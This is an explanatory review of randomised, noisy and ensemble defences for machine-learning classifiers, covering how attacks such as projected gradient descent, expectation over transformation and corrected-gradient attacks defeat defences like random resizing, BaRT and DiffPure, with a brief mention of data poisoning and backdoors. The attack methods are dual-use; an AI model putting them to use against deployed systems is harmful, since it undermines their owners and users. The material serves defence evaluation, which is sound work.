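# Randomisation, ensembles and added noise as defences for machine-learning systems: what they protect and where they fail

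## The attacks, the three techniques, and what reliable and reproducible mean

Developers use randomisation, ensembles and added noise to protect machine-learning systems from people who want them to fail. The systems are mostly classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and return one label from a fixed list. A classifier learns to do this from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers did most of their theory and testing on image classifiers, because the size of a change to an image is easy to measure. They have also applied these techniques to tampered training data and to language models.

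An ordinary classifier gives the same label each time it receives the same picture. This consistency is useful to its owner, but it also helps an attacker, who can alter pictures in private until a copy of the classifier mislabels one, then expect the real system to make the same mistake. Some developers make the system partly random, hoping that a picture that fools the copy will not reliably fool the real system. Others have several models vote, in the hope that fooling one will not be enough.

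### Altered inputs and poisoned data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection. The network labelled 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack on the same digits, which is worse than guessing.

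*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, distinguishes attackers who will accept any wrong label from those who need a particular one (a targeted attack). In malware detection, only one kind of error may matter, because an attacker gains when a malicious program is classified as harmless and gains little from the reverse.

The attacker's change to an input must be limited, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog would prove nothing about the classifier. The limit is called the perturbation budget and is usually written ε. If x is the original input, x′ the altered one and D a measure of distance, the attacker must keep D(x, x′) ≤ ε. Two common distances are L-infinity, which is the largest change to any single pixel, and L2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. They permit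 different attacks. For example, an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 may shift every pixel by 0.3, an L2 distance of 8.4, but may not turn one pixel from black to white, an L2 distance of only 1.

The budget also has to be small enough for a defence to be possible. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can tell apart. Real attackers need not respect any such limit. Carlini and colleagues concede this, and accept that resistance to small changes does not imply resistance to realistic attacks. They defend the convention because a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too.

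Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, or with documents that a language model looks up while it answers. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in 2018, describes two variants in the glossary of *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). In the first, bad training data makes the model learn something it should not, and even a small amount can sharply reduce accuracy. In the second, the attacker plants a backdoor that does not affect the model's ordinary behaviour until the attacker uses it.

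### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model and its defence in full. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a grey-box grade, which falls between these two, and a no-box grade, for an attacker with neither knowledge of the system nor direct access to it. Researchers mostly test in the white-box setting because it permits the strongest attacks. A system that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

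The preference for white-box testing follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography under which the defender assumes that the enemy knows how the mechanism works and keeps only a key secret. Applying the rule to random defences takes some care, because a random draw is itself a kind of secret. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which attacks published defences, distinguishes the distribution from which the system draws its random values from the values themselves, either of which a defender might hide. Carlini and colleagues give two conditions for a fair secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker who queries the system must be unable to extract it. Fresh randomness at each prediction satisfies both, provided that the distribution is public. A single random vector that the system adds to every output fails the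 second condition, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence in use. Much published work is unreliable because it did not test against one. Many attacks follow the model's gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would affect the error, and some defences only distort that gradient. The standard attack then fails even though the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who knows how the defence works can find them by querying the model or using a different formula for the error. Carlini and colleagues therefore regard tests against non-adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility". *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) applies the same standard, under which a study that tries only a fixed perturbation against a fixed defence cannot support a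 claim of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence. Against a random defence, the usual adaptation is to optimise the average result over many draws, which is called expectation over transformation.

That averaging takes computing time, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a small slowdown does not make a defence more robust, for example when an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

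### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack on classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. A developer trains the model by adjusting its internal weights to lower the loss, while an attacker using PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise it.

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget around it.
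2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each pixel, this shows whether a little more brightness would raise the loss or lower it.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return to the budget: if a pixel now lies further than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a chosen number of rounds, then check whether the model gets the picture wrong.

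In symbols, for an L-infinity budget,

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) ),

where xₜ is the picture after t rounds, y the correct label, θ the model's weights, L the loss, α the step size and Π the return to the budget. (The word "descent" survives because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

A pixel with brightness 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, attacked with a budget of 8 and steps of 2, may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient points towards more brightness, the first step takes it to 107. The second would take it to 109, which is over the limit, so it goes back to 108. If the gradient then changes sign because the other pixels have moved, the next step brings it down to 106. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of the full size ε.

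Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients can be. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They called the general claim a conjecture, since there might be rare points with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to. The argument also assumes that the gradient is informative. A defence that draws fresh noise at every prediction returns a somewhat different gradient each time, so an attacker who follows a single gradient at each step may not steadily increase the loss.

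The same paper also uses the attack for training. In adversarial training, the developer runs PGD on each training picture and teaches the model to label the result correctly. Formally, the developer looks for the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss within the budget. The table gives the accuracy of a network from the paper trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with the budget of 8 from the example above. The figures date from 2017 and are useful for comparison with one another.

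| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One full-size step, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. As the table shows, a robust accuracy figure is meaningful only if the attack is specified. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy is 86.0%, close to its accuracy without an attack, when the attacker works from a poorly matched copy, but less than 50% when the attacker runs a twenty-step attack on the network itself.

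Every such figure is an upper bound on the system's true worst-case performance, which usually takes too much computation to find exactly. A better attack can reduce the figure, and only a mathematical proof can establish a lower bound. Random testing cannot replace attacks, because it can easily miss rare failures that an adversary would look for directly. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

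The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. For untargeted attacks, it equals 100% minus robust accuracy only if every picture counts as an attempt. Under the 20-step attack, the CIFAR-10 network gets 54.2% of all pictures wrong, but it got 12.7% wrong before the attack. If only the pictures it first got right count as attempts, the success rate is about 47.5%. Authors differ on which convention they use. The rate is lower still for targeted attacks, because most wrong labels count as failures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems such as robots, states that success rates cannot be compared directly across threat models or objectives, so the success of a planted backdoor and the damage from a sticker on an object measure different risks.

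### Where the three techniques act

Randomisation adds random choices to the steps around the model. The system might resize a picture by a random amount or apply one of several filters at random before passing it to the classifier, or it might hold several models and pick one at random to classify the picture.

Adding noise means adding small random numbers to the pixels of the input or to the intermediate values that a network computes. The model stays the same, but the values it computes change slightly on each run.

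Voting combines the outputs of several models, called the members of an ensemble, by taking the majority label or averaging their scores. Once the developer has trained the members, this process need not involve any randomness.

In practice the three techniques overlap. Adding noise to the pixels is one kind of random transformation. A system can also make many noisy copies of one picture, pass each through the same classifier and return the majority label. This is an ensemble whose members are the same model and differ only in the noise each receives. It is the basis of randomised smoothing, the one noise defence with a widely used guarantee.

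Picking one model at random and taking a majority vote can give very different results under attack. Suppose an attacker's picture fools two models out of five. A random pick gives the right label 60% of the time, and a majority vote gives it every time. If the picture fools three of the five, the random pick is still right 40% of the time, but the vote always fails. Voting makes the outcome consistent, while a random pick leaves both the attacker and the system's owner unsure of the result.

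### Reliable and reproducible

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, make technical robustness one of seven requirements and say that systems should be "accurate, reliable and reproducible". The group defines the last two terms in its 2020 assessment list, a tool for organisations to check their own systems. A system is reliable if it does what people expect of it, including on new inputs that were not used in its training or testing. Reproducibility is the closeness between the results of two actions, such as two experiments, that have the same input and use the same documented method. Because closeness is a matter of degree, a random defence whose answers vary slightly may still count as reproducible under this definition.

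The group also asks developers whether they have planned for faults with a duplicate or parallel system, and whether they have a procedure for results with low confidence. Both questions bear on voting, because an ensemble is one sort of parallel system, and a system that abstains when its votes are too close has such a procedure built in. There is some evidence that ensembles help in general. CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* compared more than 500 models on recognising animal species, classifying cancer and reading satellite images. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising what appears to be the same study, reports that five measures of reliability moved mostly independently of each other, while ensembling improved all five. The gain may not survive an attacker who designs against every member at once. A backup protects against accidents because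 two systems seldom break by chance at the same moment, but an attacker can try to make both fail together. *Towards Safe World Models* likewise says that evidence of resistance to random corruption is not evidence of resistance to an adaptive adversary.

"Reproducible" causes more trouble, because people use it for at least three properties that can come apart.

Repeatability, the narrowest of these terms, means that the same model gives the same output when run again on the same input. AI4Europe (2025) describes it as re-running an experiment with the same environment, code, data and configuration and getting consistent results. The European Defence Agency has a comparable definition for measurement, in which the same operator takes repeated readings in the same place with the same equipment and reports their standard deviation.

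Agreement across retraining is a property of the training procedure. To check it, a developer trains a model twice with different seeds (the numbers from which a computer generates its random choices) and compares the predictions, which seldom match completely. Gundersen, in *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, observes that when training involves randomness, each newly trained model gives slightly different results on the same test data.

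The third property is whether another team can obtain a published robustness figure. The terminology is unsettled. According to Kowald's lecture slides, the Association for Computing Machinery calls a result reproducible when a different team obtains it with the same experimental setup, and replicable when the setup differs too. IJCAI's *Reproducibility* guidance for its 2026 conference asks that the same data and analytical tools yield the reported results. Gundersen does not count simply doing the same thing again as reproducibility, and grades reproducibility by how much carries over. An image experiment is "outcome reproducible" if every image receives the same label as before, "analysis reproducible" if some labels change but the same analysis supports the same conclusion, and "inferentially reproducible" if even a different analysis supports that conclusion.

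These grades suit random defences fairly well. A classifier that adds fresh noise at each prediction is not repeatable, because it may call a borderline picture a cat on one run and a dog on the next. But if two teams each run it on the same 10,000 attacked pictures, independent noise gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point, so the teams will probably publish nearly the same figure. The opposite case is at least as common in this field. A deterministic model repeats its answers perfectly, but another team using an adaptive attack finds only a fraction of the high robust accuracy first reported. Fixing the seed would not prevent this. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing defences to be incorrect.

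Developers add randomness so that an attacker cannot predict what the system will do with a given input, but the system's owner needs to be able to predict it. PANELFIT's *Reliability and reproducibility*, a page of guidance on AI, gives two reasons: reproducing a faulty result is a way to find its cause, and people may lose trust in a system whose results nobody can reproduce. An owner can record the seed behind each prediction and replay the prediction later. Anyone else who obtains the record can do the same, and an attacker who learns a seed before the system uses it can again test attacks in private against a deterministic model.

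## Random transformations and purification of the input

The simplest way to add randomness is to alter each image randomly before it reaches the classifier. The attacker then cannot know exactly which pixels the classifier will receive. This method appeals to developers because it works with a classifier they already have.

### Random resizing and the barrage of transforms

In 2018 Xie and colleagues proposed resizing each picture to a random size and padding it randomly with zeros (black pixels). If the model takes pictures 330 pixels square and the system scales one to 310, the smaller picture can go in 21 × 21 = 441 positions, and every other size has its own set of positions. A person would see the same photograph each time, but the model receives different values at almost every pixel, because resizing blends neighbouring pixels and padding shifts them all.

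An adversarial perturbation is a fine pattern tuned to the model's response at particular pixels. If the attacker computes it on the classifier alone, random resizing blurs the pattern and random padding moves it out of place. An attacker who knows about the random step can include one random choice of size and padding in the calculation, but the resulting pattern is tuned to that choice, and the system will make a different choice when it processes the image.

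Raff and colleagues went further in 2019 with the barrage of random transforms, or BaRT, which has 25 kinds of transformation and also chooses the settings of each at random. One of them adds noise whose distribution and strength vary from picture to picture. BaRT applies several transformations in a row, so the model sees a picture that differs from the original in many ways. According to Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, this complexity protected BaRT for three years, until Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner broke it with an elaborate attack designed for it.

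How well such defences work depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) compared three of them in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, including random cropping with rescaling and a method of their own. Their method adds random noise to every pixel, then reduces the number of brightness levels or smooths the picture. They found that well-chosen randomness helped against black-box attackers and against grey-box attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence, with little loss of accuracy. White-box attackers defeated all three methods, although more randomness forced them to run more iterations or make larger changes, which may matter where an attacker has to work in real time.

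### Obfuscated gradients

Obfuscated gradients are gradients that a defence has distorted while leaving the adversarial examples in place. The distortion can arise in several ways.

Some defences transform the input with a step that has no useful gradient. For example, a system might turn each pixel white if its brightness is above 0.5 and black otherwise. Changing a pixel from 0.30 to 0.31 then leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show an attacker which way to change the pixel. But a tiny increase in brightness can still turn a pixel at 0.49 from black to white.

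A long chain of calculations can have a similar effect. The gradient of the whole chain is the product of the gradients of its steps, so if each of 100 steps multiplies it by 0.9, less than 0.003% of it remains. If the factors are above 1, the gradient can explode instead.

Random steps distort the gradient differently. The attacker gets a correct gradient for one draw, but the system will not use that draw again.

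For steps without a useful gradient, attackers use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real transformation on the forward pass, so the model receives the same input as it would in use. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, they replace the transformation with a smooth function, usually the identity function, which leaves the picture unchanged. The identity function works if the transformed picture is close to the original.

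### Expectation over transformation

For random steps, the remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. Let θ stand for all the random choices the defence makes, t_θ for the transformation that results, and f for the classifier. Against an undefended model the attacker maximises the loss L(f(x′), y). Against a random defence that loss changes from draw to draw, so the attacker maximises its average:

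L̄(x′) = E_θ [ L( f(t_θ(x′)), y ) ], with D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The defence draws θ from the same distribution whatever the picture is. The gradient of the average is therefore the average of the gradients, and the attacker can estimate it from m sampled draws θ₁, …, θ_m:

∇L̄(x′) = E_θ [ ∇ L( f(t_θ(x′)), y ) ] ≈ (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ L( f(t_θⱼ(x′)), y ).

A white-box attacker knows the distribution of the random transformations and can sample from it, but doesn't know which values the real system will draw. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over several samples and uses this estimate in PGD in place of the ordinary gradient. An attack with k steps and m samples per step requires k × m gradient computations.

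Averaging removes most of the defence's noise because each sampled gradient is the true average gradient plus an error specific to that draw. The errors are independent and have a mean of zero, so they largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the remaining error after m draws is proportional to 1/√m. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Suppose the true gradient at one pixel is 1 and each draw adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. One draw gives the right sign only 63% of the time. Averaging 30 draws reduces the standard deviation of the error to about 0.55 and gives the right sign 97% of the time.

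The attacker does not need to predict the next draw, because maximising the average loss over the draws leads to a picture that fools the model under most of them, if such a picture exists. It could be a pattern coarse enough to survive blurring and shifting. If different draws had entirely different weaknesses, no single picture could exploit them all, and the average gradient might not give a useful direction.

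### How little randomness most defences contain

Researchers had generally assumed that a random defence at least forces the attacker to average over its randomness. In 2022 Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* by running attacks without the averaging.

They began with a defence that rotates each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. They tested it on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and the attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. One attack took ten steps with five random rotations per step, and the other took 50 steps with one rotation per step, so both used 50 gradient computations. Both attacks made the model misclassify every picture, and when the aim was a particular wrong label, each succeeded 99.0% of the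 time.

Gao and colleagues then used PGD without averaging to attack five published defences that earlier researchers had broken by averaging over random draws. Against random resizing and padding, the earlier attack always succeeded, using 1,000 steps with 30 draws each. PGD without averaging also always succeeded, in 200 steps, with 1/150 as many gradient computations. Against the random image transformations of Guo and colleagues, it succeeded 99.0% of the time with 1,000 gradient computations instead of 30,000. Its success rates against the other three defences were between 96.1% and 100%.

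This is because PGD already averages over time. Each step uses a fresh draw, and if the steps are small, the errors of successive draws cancel much as they would if several draws were averaged within one step. In the pixel example, about 19 of 30 small steps with one draw each would go the right way and about 11 the wrong way, a net gain of eight steps. Earlier failures of ordinary attacks were therefore partly due to poor tuning, since the same attack works with more, smaller steps.

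Averaging over random draws helps the attack when the randomness is large enough. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 on every pixel (brightness runs from 0 to 1), 100 steps with ten draws each reached the attacker's chosen label for 40.3% of pictures, against 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. Gao and colleagues recommend that evaluators try a well-tuned ordinary attack before adding averaging, because a defence that fails against the ordinary attack also offers no protection against weaker attackers.

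### Protection fades as the model learns to ignore the transformation

The obvious repair is more randomness, but a model makes mistakes on heavily transformed pictures if it has never seen any. Developers therefore fine-tune it on transformed pictures until it recognises them. Gao and colleagues call a model invariant to a defence when

F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every draw θ and every picture x,

where F is the label the model returns. A perfectly invariant model gives the same answer with the transformation as without it, so the transformation cannot stop any attack.

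They work through the loss of protection in a problem where each input is a single number instead of a picture. Inputs in classes +1 and −1 are normally distributed with means of +1 and −1, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker may shift an input by up to ε.

1. Without a defence, the classifier answers with the sign of the input x.
2. The developer adds a random number θ with mean 1 and standard deviation σ to each input and leaves the classifier alone. The shift carries many inputs of class −1 to the wrong side of zero.
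3. The developer retrains the classifier on shifted inputs. It learns to subtract the average shift and now answers with the sign of x + θ − 1.
4. To get stable answers, the developer takes a majority vote over many draws. The remaining noise cancels, and the answer is again the sign of x.

With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give the following figures.

| Stage | Right without an attack | Still right under attack, among those first right | Right under attack, among all inputs |
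|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| 2. Random shift added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| 3. Classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| 4. Majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as in the third column, where the defence helps at stage 2 but the benefit disappears as accuracy recovers. The last column counts all inputs, and there the defended classifier is correct less often under attack than the undefended one at stages 2 and 3, because the defence causes errors that would otherwise require an attacker. In this problem, that is true at any noise level if ε is below 1. Gao and colleagues similarly conclude that the apparent robustness of such defences results from errors the defences introduce.

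They found the same pattern in real networks. On ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, they applied up to six BaRT transformations to a network that was 96.9% accurate without them. Fine-tuning brought accuracy on transformed pictures above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With strong Gaussian noise, attacks meant to produce a particular wrong label almost always failed before fine-tuning and succeeded much more often afterwards.

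The trade-off between invariance and protection holds by definition for a perfectly invariant model. Gao and colleagues' theorem that protection strictly decreases as invariance rises covers a narrower case, in which averaging out the noise restores the original classifier. That need not happen in a deep network, because its boundaries between classes are curved and the majority label over many noisy copies can differ from the label of the clean picture. In their experiments, Gaussian noise lost much of its effect after fine-tuning, but not all of it. Under some conditions, noise even makes it possible to prove that a model is robust.

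The definition is also stricter than users need, because it requires invariance on every picture and they need it only on natural ones. A defence that left natural pictures alone and disrupted only attacked ones could keep both its accuracy and its protection, which Gao and colleagues suggest as a direction for future work. Purification is an attempt at something similar.

### Purification with a diffusion model

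A diffusion model is trained to generate images by starting from random noise and removing it gradually. DiffPure, a defence introduced by Nie and colleagues in 2022, adds enough random noise to an image to obscure the attacker's changes, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before the image goes to the classifier.

The first half is a single formula. If x is the incoming picture and n is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noisy picture is

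x(t\*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n,

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noising steps t\* grows. In a common schedule with 1,000 steps, 100 steps reduce α to about 0.9. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, on a scale where brightness runs from −1 to 1. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change a pixel by 0.06 on that scale, about a fifth as much.

In the second half, a network estimates the noise in the picture and the system removes a small part of that noise, usually adding a little fresh noise. It repeats this until the picture is clean. The result shows roughly the same object with newly generated detail, and two runs on the same input can differ visibly.

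The method is meant to work because noise makes attacked and clean pictures statistically alike, so the model's reconstructions of them should be alike too. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much erases the object. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied the number of noising steps from 30 to 300. Accuracy on clean pictures fell as the number of steps increased, but robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then fell. *DiffAttack* (2023) likewise found that a moderate number of steps was best for robustness.

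DiffPure is hard to attack in practice because the gradient has to pass back through dozens or hundreds of runs of a large network, and storing all the intermediate results takes more memory than most attackers have. Nie and colleagues tested their defence with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing those results. The method is exact in theory, but the computed gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solver.

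Lee and Kim instead computed the gradient through a purifier that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, which fits into memory, and used that gradient to attack the full-length purifier. They tested 512 images from CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. With 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% against gradients from the adjoint method and 46.84% against gradients from the shorter purifier. It was 63.60% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and 81.45% against BPDA. The weakest of these attacks thus gave a robust accuracy almost 35 percentage points higher than the strongest.

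*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that BPDA assumes purification brings an attacked picture close to a clean one, which is why BPDA did badly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how purifiers change clean pictures. Blurring and JPEG compression leave them nearly unchanged, so treating the purifier as if it did nothing is a fair approximation. The approximation fails for diffusion purifiers because they restructure even clean pictures. The same paper also found that purifiers seldom restore the original picture. More often they smooth the attacker's changes into a consistent direction, which weakens the changes without reversing them.

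### Tougher tests of DiffPure

Defenders accepted much of this criticism. Lee and Kim proposed a gentler schedule with eight rounds of purification and a vote over ten runs, which raised robust accuracy from 46.84% to 55.82% under their own attack. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) adopted their test and claimed a gain of 17.22 percentage points from steering the purifier with a robust guide. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purifier, judged the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and ran PGD with full gradients and many draws. Adding more steps or draws did not increase this attack's success rate.

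*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) investigated where the remaining robustness comes from by also giving the attacker the random draws, so that unpredictability no longer served as a defence. It concluded that these purifiers rely on randomness to evade the attack and have little ability to remove perturbations. It proposed training the diffusion model on attacked images so that it would learn to remove the perturbations.

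That reliance on randomness also raised doubts about the attacks. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argued that averaging gradients over random draws can mislead an attacker when different draws have different weaknesses. Suppose brightening a patch fools the model on half of the purified versions and darkening it fools the model on the other half. The two gradients cancel and the attack stalls, although either change alone would work half the time. The DiffHammer attack estimates at each step which draws are vulnerable to the same change and gives them more weight in the average.

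Most earlier tests purified each finished adversarial picture once. But a random defence can give a different answer each time, and an attacker trying to log in to an account needs only one success. Wang and colleagues purified each picture ten times and reported both the average accuracy and the worst case, which counts a picture as a failure if any of the ten answers is wrong. DiffPure scored 42.54% on average and 22.66% in the worst case. For 46.3% of pictures, the attack succeeded on some purifications and failed on others.

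Part of that gap comes from DiffPure's own randomness. Without any attack, DiffPure was right 90.98% of the time on average, but it classified only 76.56% of pictures correctly in all ten runs, so many natural pictures change label from one run to the next. DiffPure therefore does not escape the trade-off, because its randomness affects natural pictures as well as attacked ones.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; last revised February 2026) found errors in the gradients that previous attacks had used. For instance, rounding in a popular software library could make the denoising network run at slightly different time steps in the forward and backward calculations. Other attacks used too few random draws or left out part of the gradient. With corrected gradients, AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 17.19% in the worst of ten runs. When the system took a majority vote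 over ten purified copies, robust accuracy was 39.45%.

All the figures in the table are for CIFAR-10 with the same budget, but the counting rules differ. In the tests shown, Lee and Kim used a smaller classifier than Wang and Kassis did. With the larger one, Lee and Kim measured 51.13% instead of 46.84%.

| Test of DiffPure | Attack | What counts as right | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | PGD, adjoint gradients | Mean of five repeats | 74.38% |
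| Lee and Kim | PGD, gradients from a shorter purifier | Mean of five repeats | 46.84% |
| Wang and colleagues | Weighted average of gradients | Average of ten runs | 42.54% |
| Wang and colleagues | Weighted average of gradients | All ten runs right | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | All ten runs right | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Majority of ten runs | 39.45% |

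Much of the fall below 40% comes from the stricter count. When Kassis and colleagues used the older practice of one purification per picture, their corrected gradients left DiffPure at 48.05%, though with only ten attack steps. Because of the stricter count, the difference between 17.19% and 39.45% does not mean that voting more than doubles the robustness of a prediction. Lee and Kim found that voting over several runs improved accuracy on clean pictures and left robust accuracy about the same. Voting does stop attackers from benefiting by resubmitting a picture until one run fails, which matters most for services that cannot limit retries, such as spam filters.

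Kassis and colleagues disagree with Wang and colleagues about averaging. They argue that an accurate gradient lets an ordinary attack make the diffusion model itself generate pictures the classifier gets wrong, which would make selecting vulnerable draws unnecessary. Their theorem describes what such an attack optimises but does not predict how often it succeeds, so the question has to be tested by experiment. With corrected gradients, Wang's method did better against DiffPure in the worst-of-ten test (10.16% against 17.19%) and about equally well under voting. Against a related purifier, GDMP, it did clearly worse under voting. Kassis and colleagues attribute the first difference to chance, but it amounts to 18 of 256 pictures, which is rather a lot for chance alone.

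Kassis and colleagues obtained the lowest figures for DiffPure with a different kind of attack, which makes smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels and are harder to mask with noise. DiffPure's accuracy under majority voting fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 0.78% even with an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure. The attack limits the change with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people, instead of keeping to the 8/255 budget, so its results do not belong in the table.

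Kassis and colleagues also tested MimicDiffusion, a later purifier that generates its output entirely from noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs a second derivative, which standard software does not compute by default. When Kassis and colleagues included it, accuracy under majority voting fell to 25.78%, below that of the older DiffPure. This is a clear case of an obfuscated gradient. Carlini and colleagues had set out how to test for this problem four years earlier.

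### Newer purifiers and stronger classifiers

*TARO* (2026), which cites the work of Kassis and colleagues, again proposes diffusion models as purifiers. Previous repairs to DiffPure did well in their designers' own tests, so a new purifier needs to be attacked independently. Such attacks take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that a limited attack on a weakened purifier with only nine diffusion steps took two days on two high-end graphics processors and left a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%.

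Favourable results still appear when the attack does not account for the purifier. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that DiffPure and a newer method substantially restore accuracy on attacked pictures, but its attacks did not use gradients computed through the purifier. The result applies to an attacker who does not know about the defence or cannot attack it directly. Purification can be useful against such attackers. Lee and Kim's improved version kept 89.38% accuracy against Square, a black-box attack.

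Adversarial training generally protects better than purification against a white-box attacker. In Lee and Kim's comparison on CIFAR-10, the best of the smaller adversarially trained classifiers kept 66.01% accuracy under PGD, ten points more than their improved purifier, although the purifier was slightly ahead on ImageNet. Placing a purifier with 100 noising steps in front of an adversarially trained classifier reduced the classifier's robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%, and Wang and colleagues also found that purification weakened robust classifiers in most cases. Those classifiers were trained to resist small, deliberate changes to real pictures, but the purifier gave them reconstructed pictures with random changes.

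## Noise inside the model and in its answers

A developer can also randomise the network instead of the picture. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up and passes on the results, called activations. The developer can add noise to the activations, the weights or the final scores.

Noise can undo an attack because adversarial examples are fragile. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) found that a network's confidence curves about ten times more sharply around attacked pictures than around natural ones. A little noise therefore often restores an attacked picture's correct label without changing a natural picture's label. But an attacker who accepts a slightly larger change to the picture can make an attack that survives the noise, even without knowing which defence is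 in use.

### Noise layers

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, add Gaussian noise before every convolution layer (a layer that slides small filters across the picture). With pixel brightness running from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 before the first such layer and 0.1 before the others. The system runs each picture through the network n times with fresh noise, adds up the class probabilities and returns the class with the largest total:

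p = Σⱼ f(x; εⱼ), where εⱼ is the noise in run j.

Accuracy stops improving at about ten runs, though the main experiments used 50. The network also has to be trained with the noise. When Liu and colleagues added noise to a network trained without it, accuracy fell to about 20% even with no attack.

Training with noise has a second effect, which follows from expanding the loss for small noise:

average noisy loss ≈ ordinary loss + (σ²/2) · Tr(H),

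where H holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noise, and Tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. Training thus penalises curvature and flattens the loss around the training pictures. Liu and colleagues go on to equate this with a limit on how fast the loss can change, but that step assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. Still, a flatter loss would be a real gain in robustness, and averaging over the noise would not remove it.

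They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest L2 change that causes an error, and adapted the attack to the noise. At an average L2 change of 0.21, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on an undefended network and about 20% of the time on the defended one. Under weaker attacks, combining 50 runs was about eight percentage points more accurate than using a single run. Under the strongest attacks it was less accurate, probably because most of the noisy runs were then wrong.

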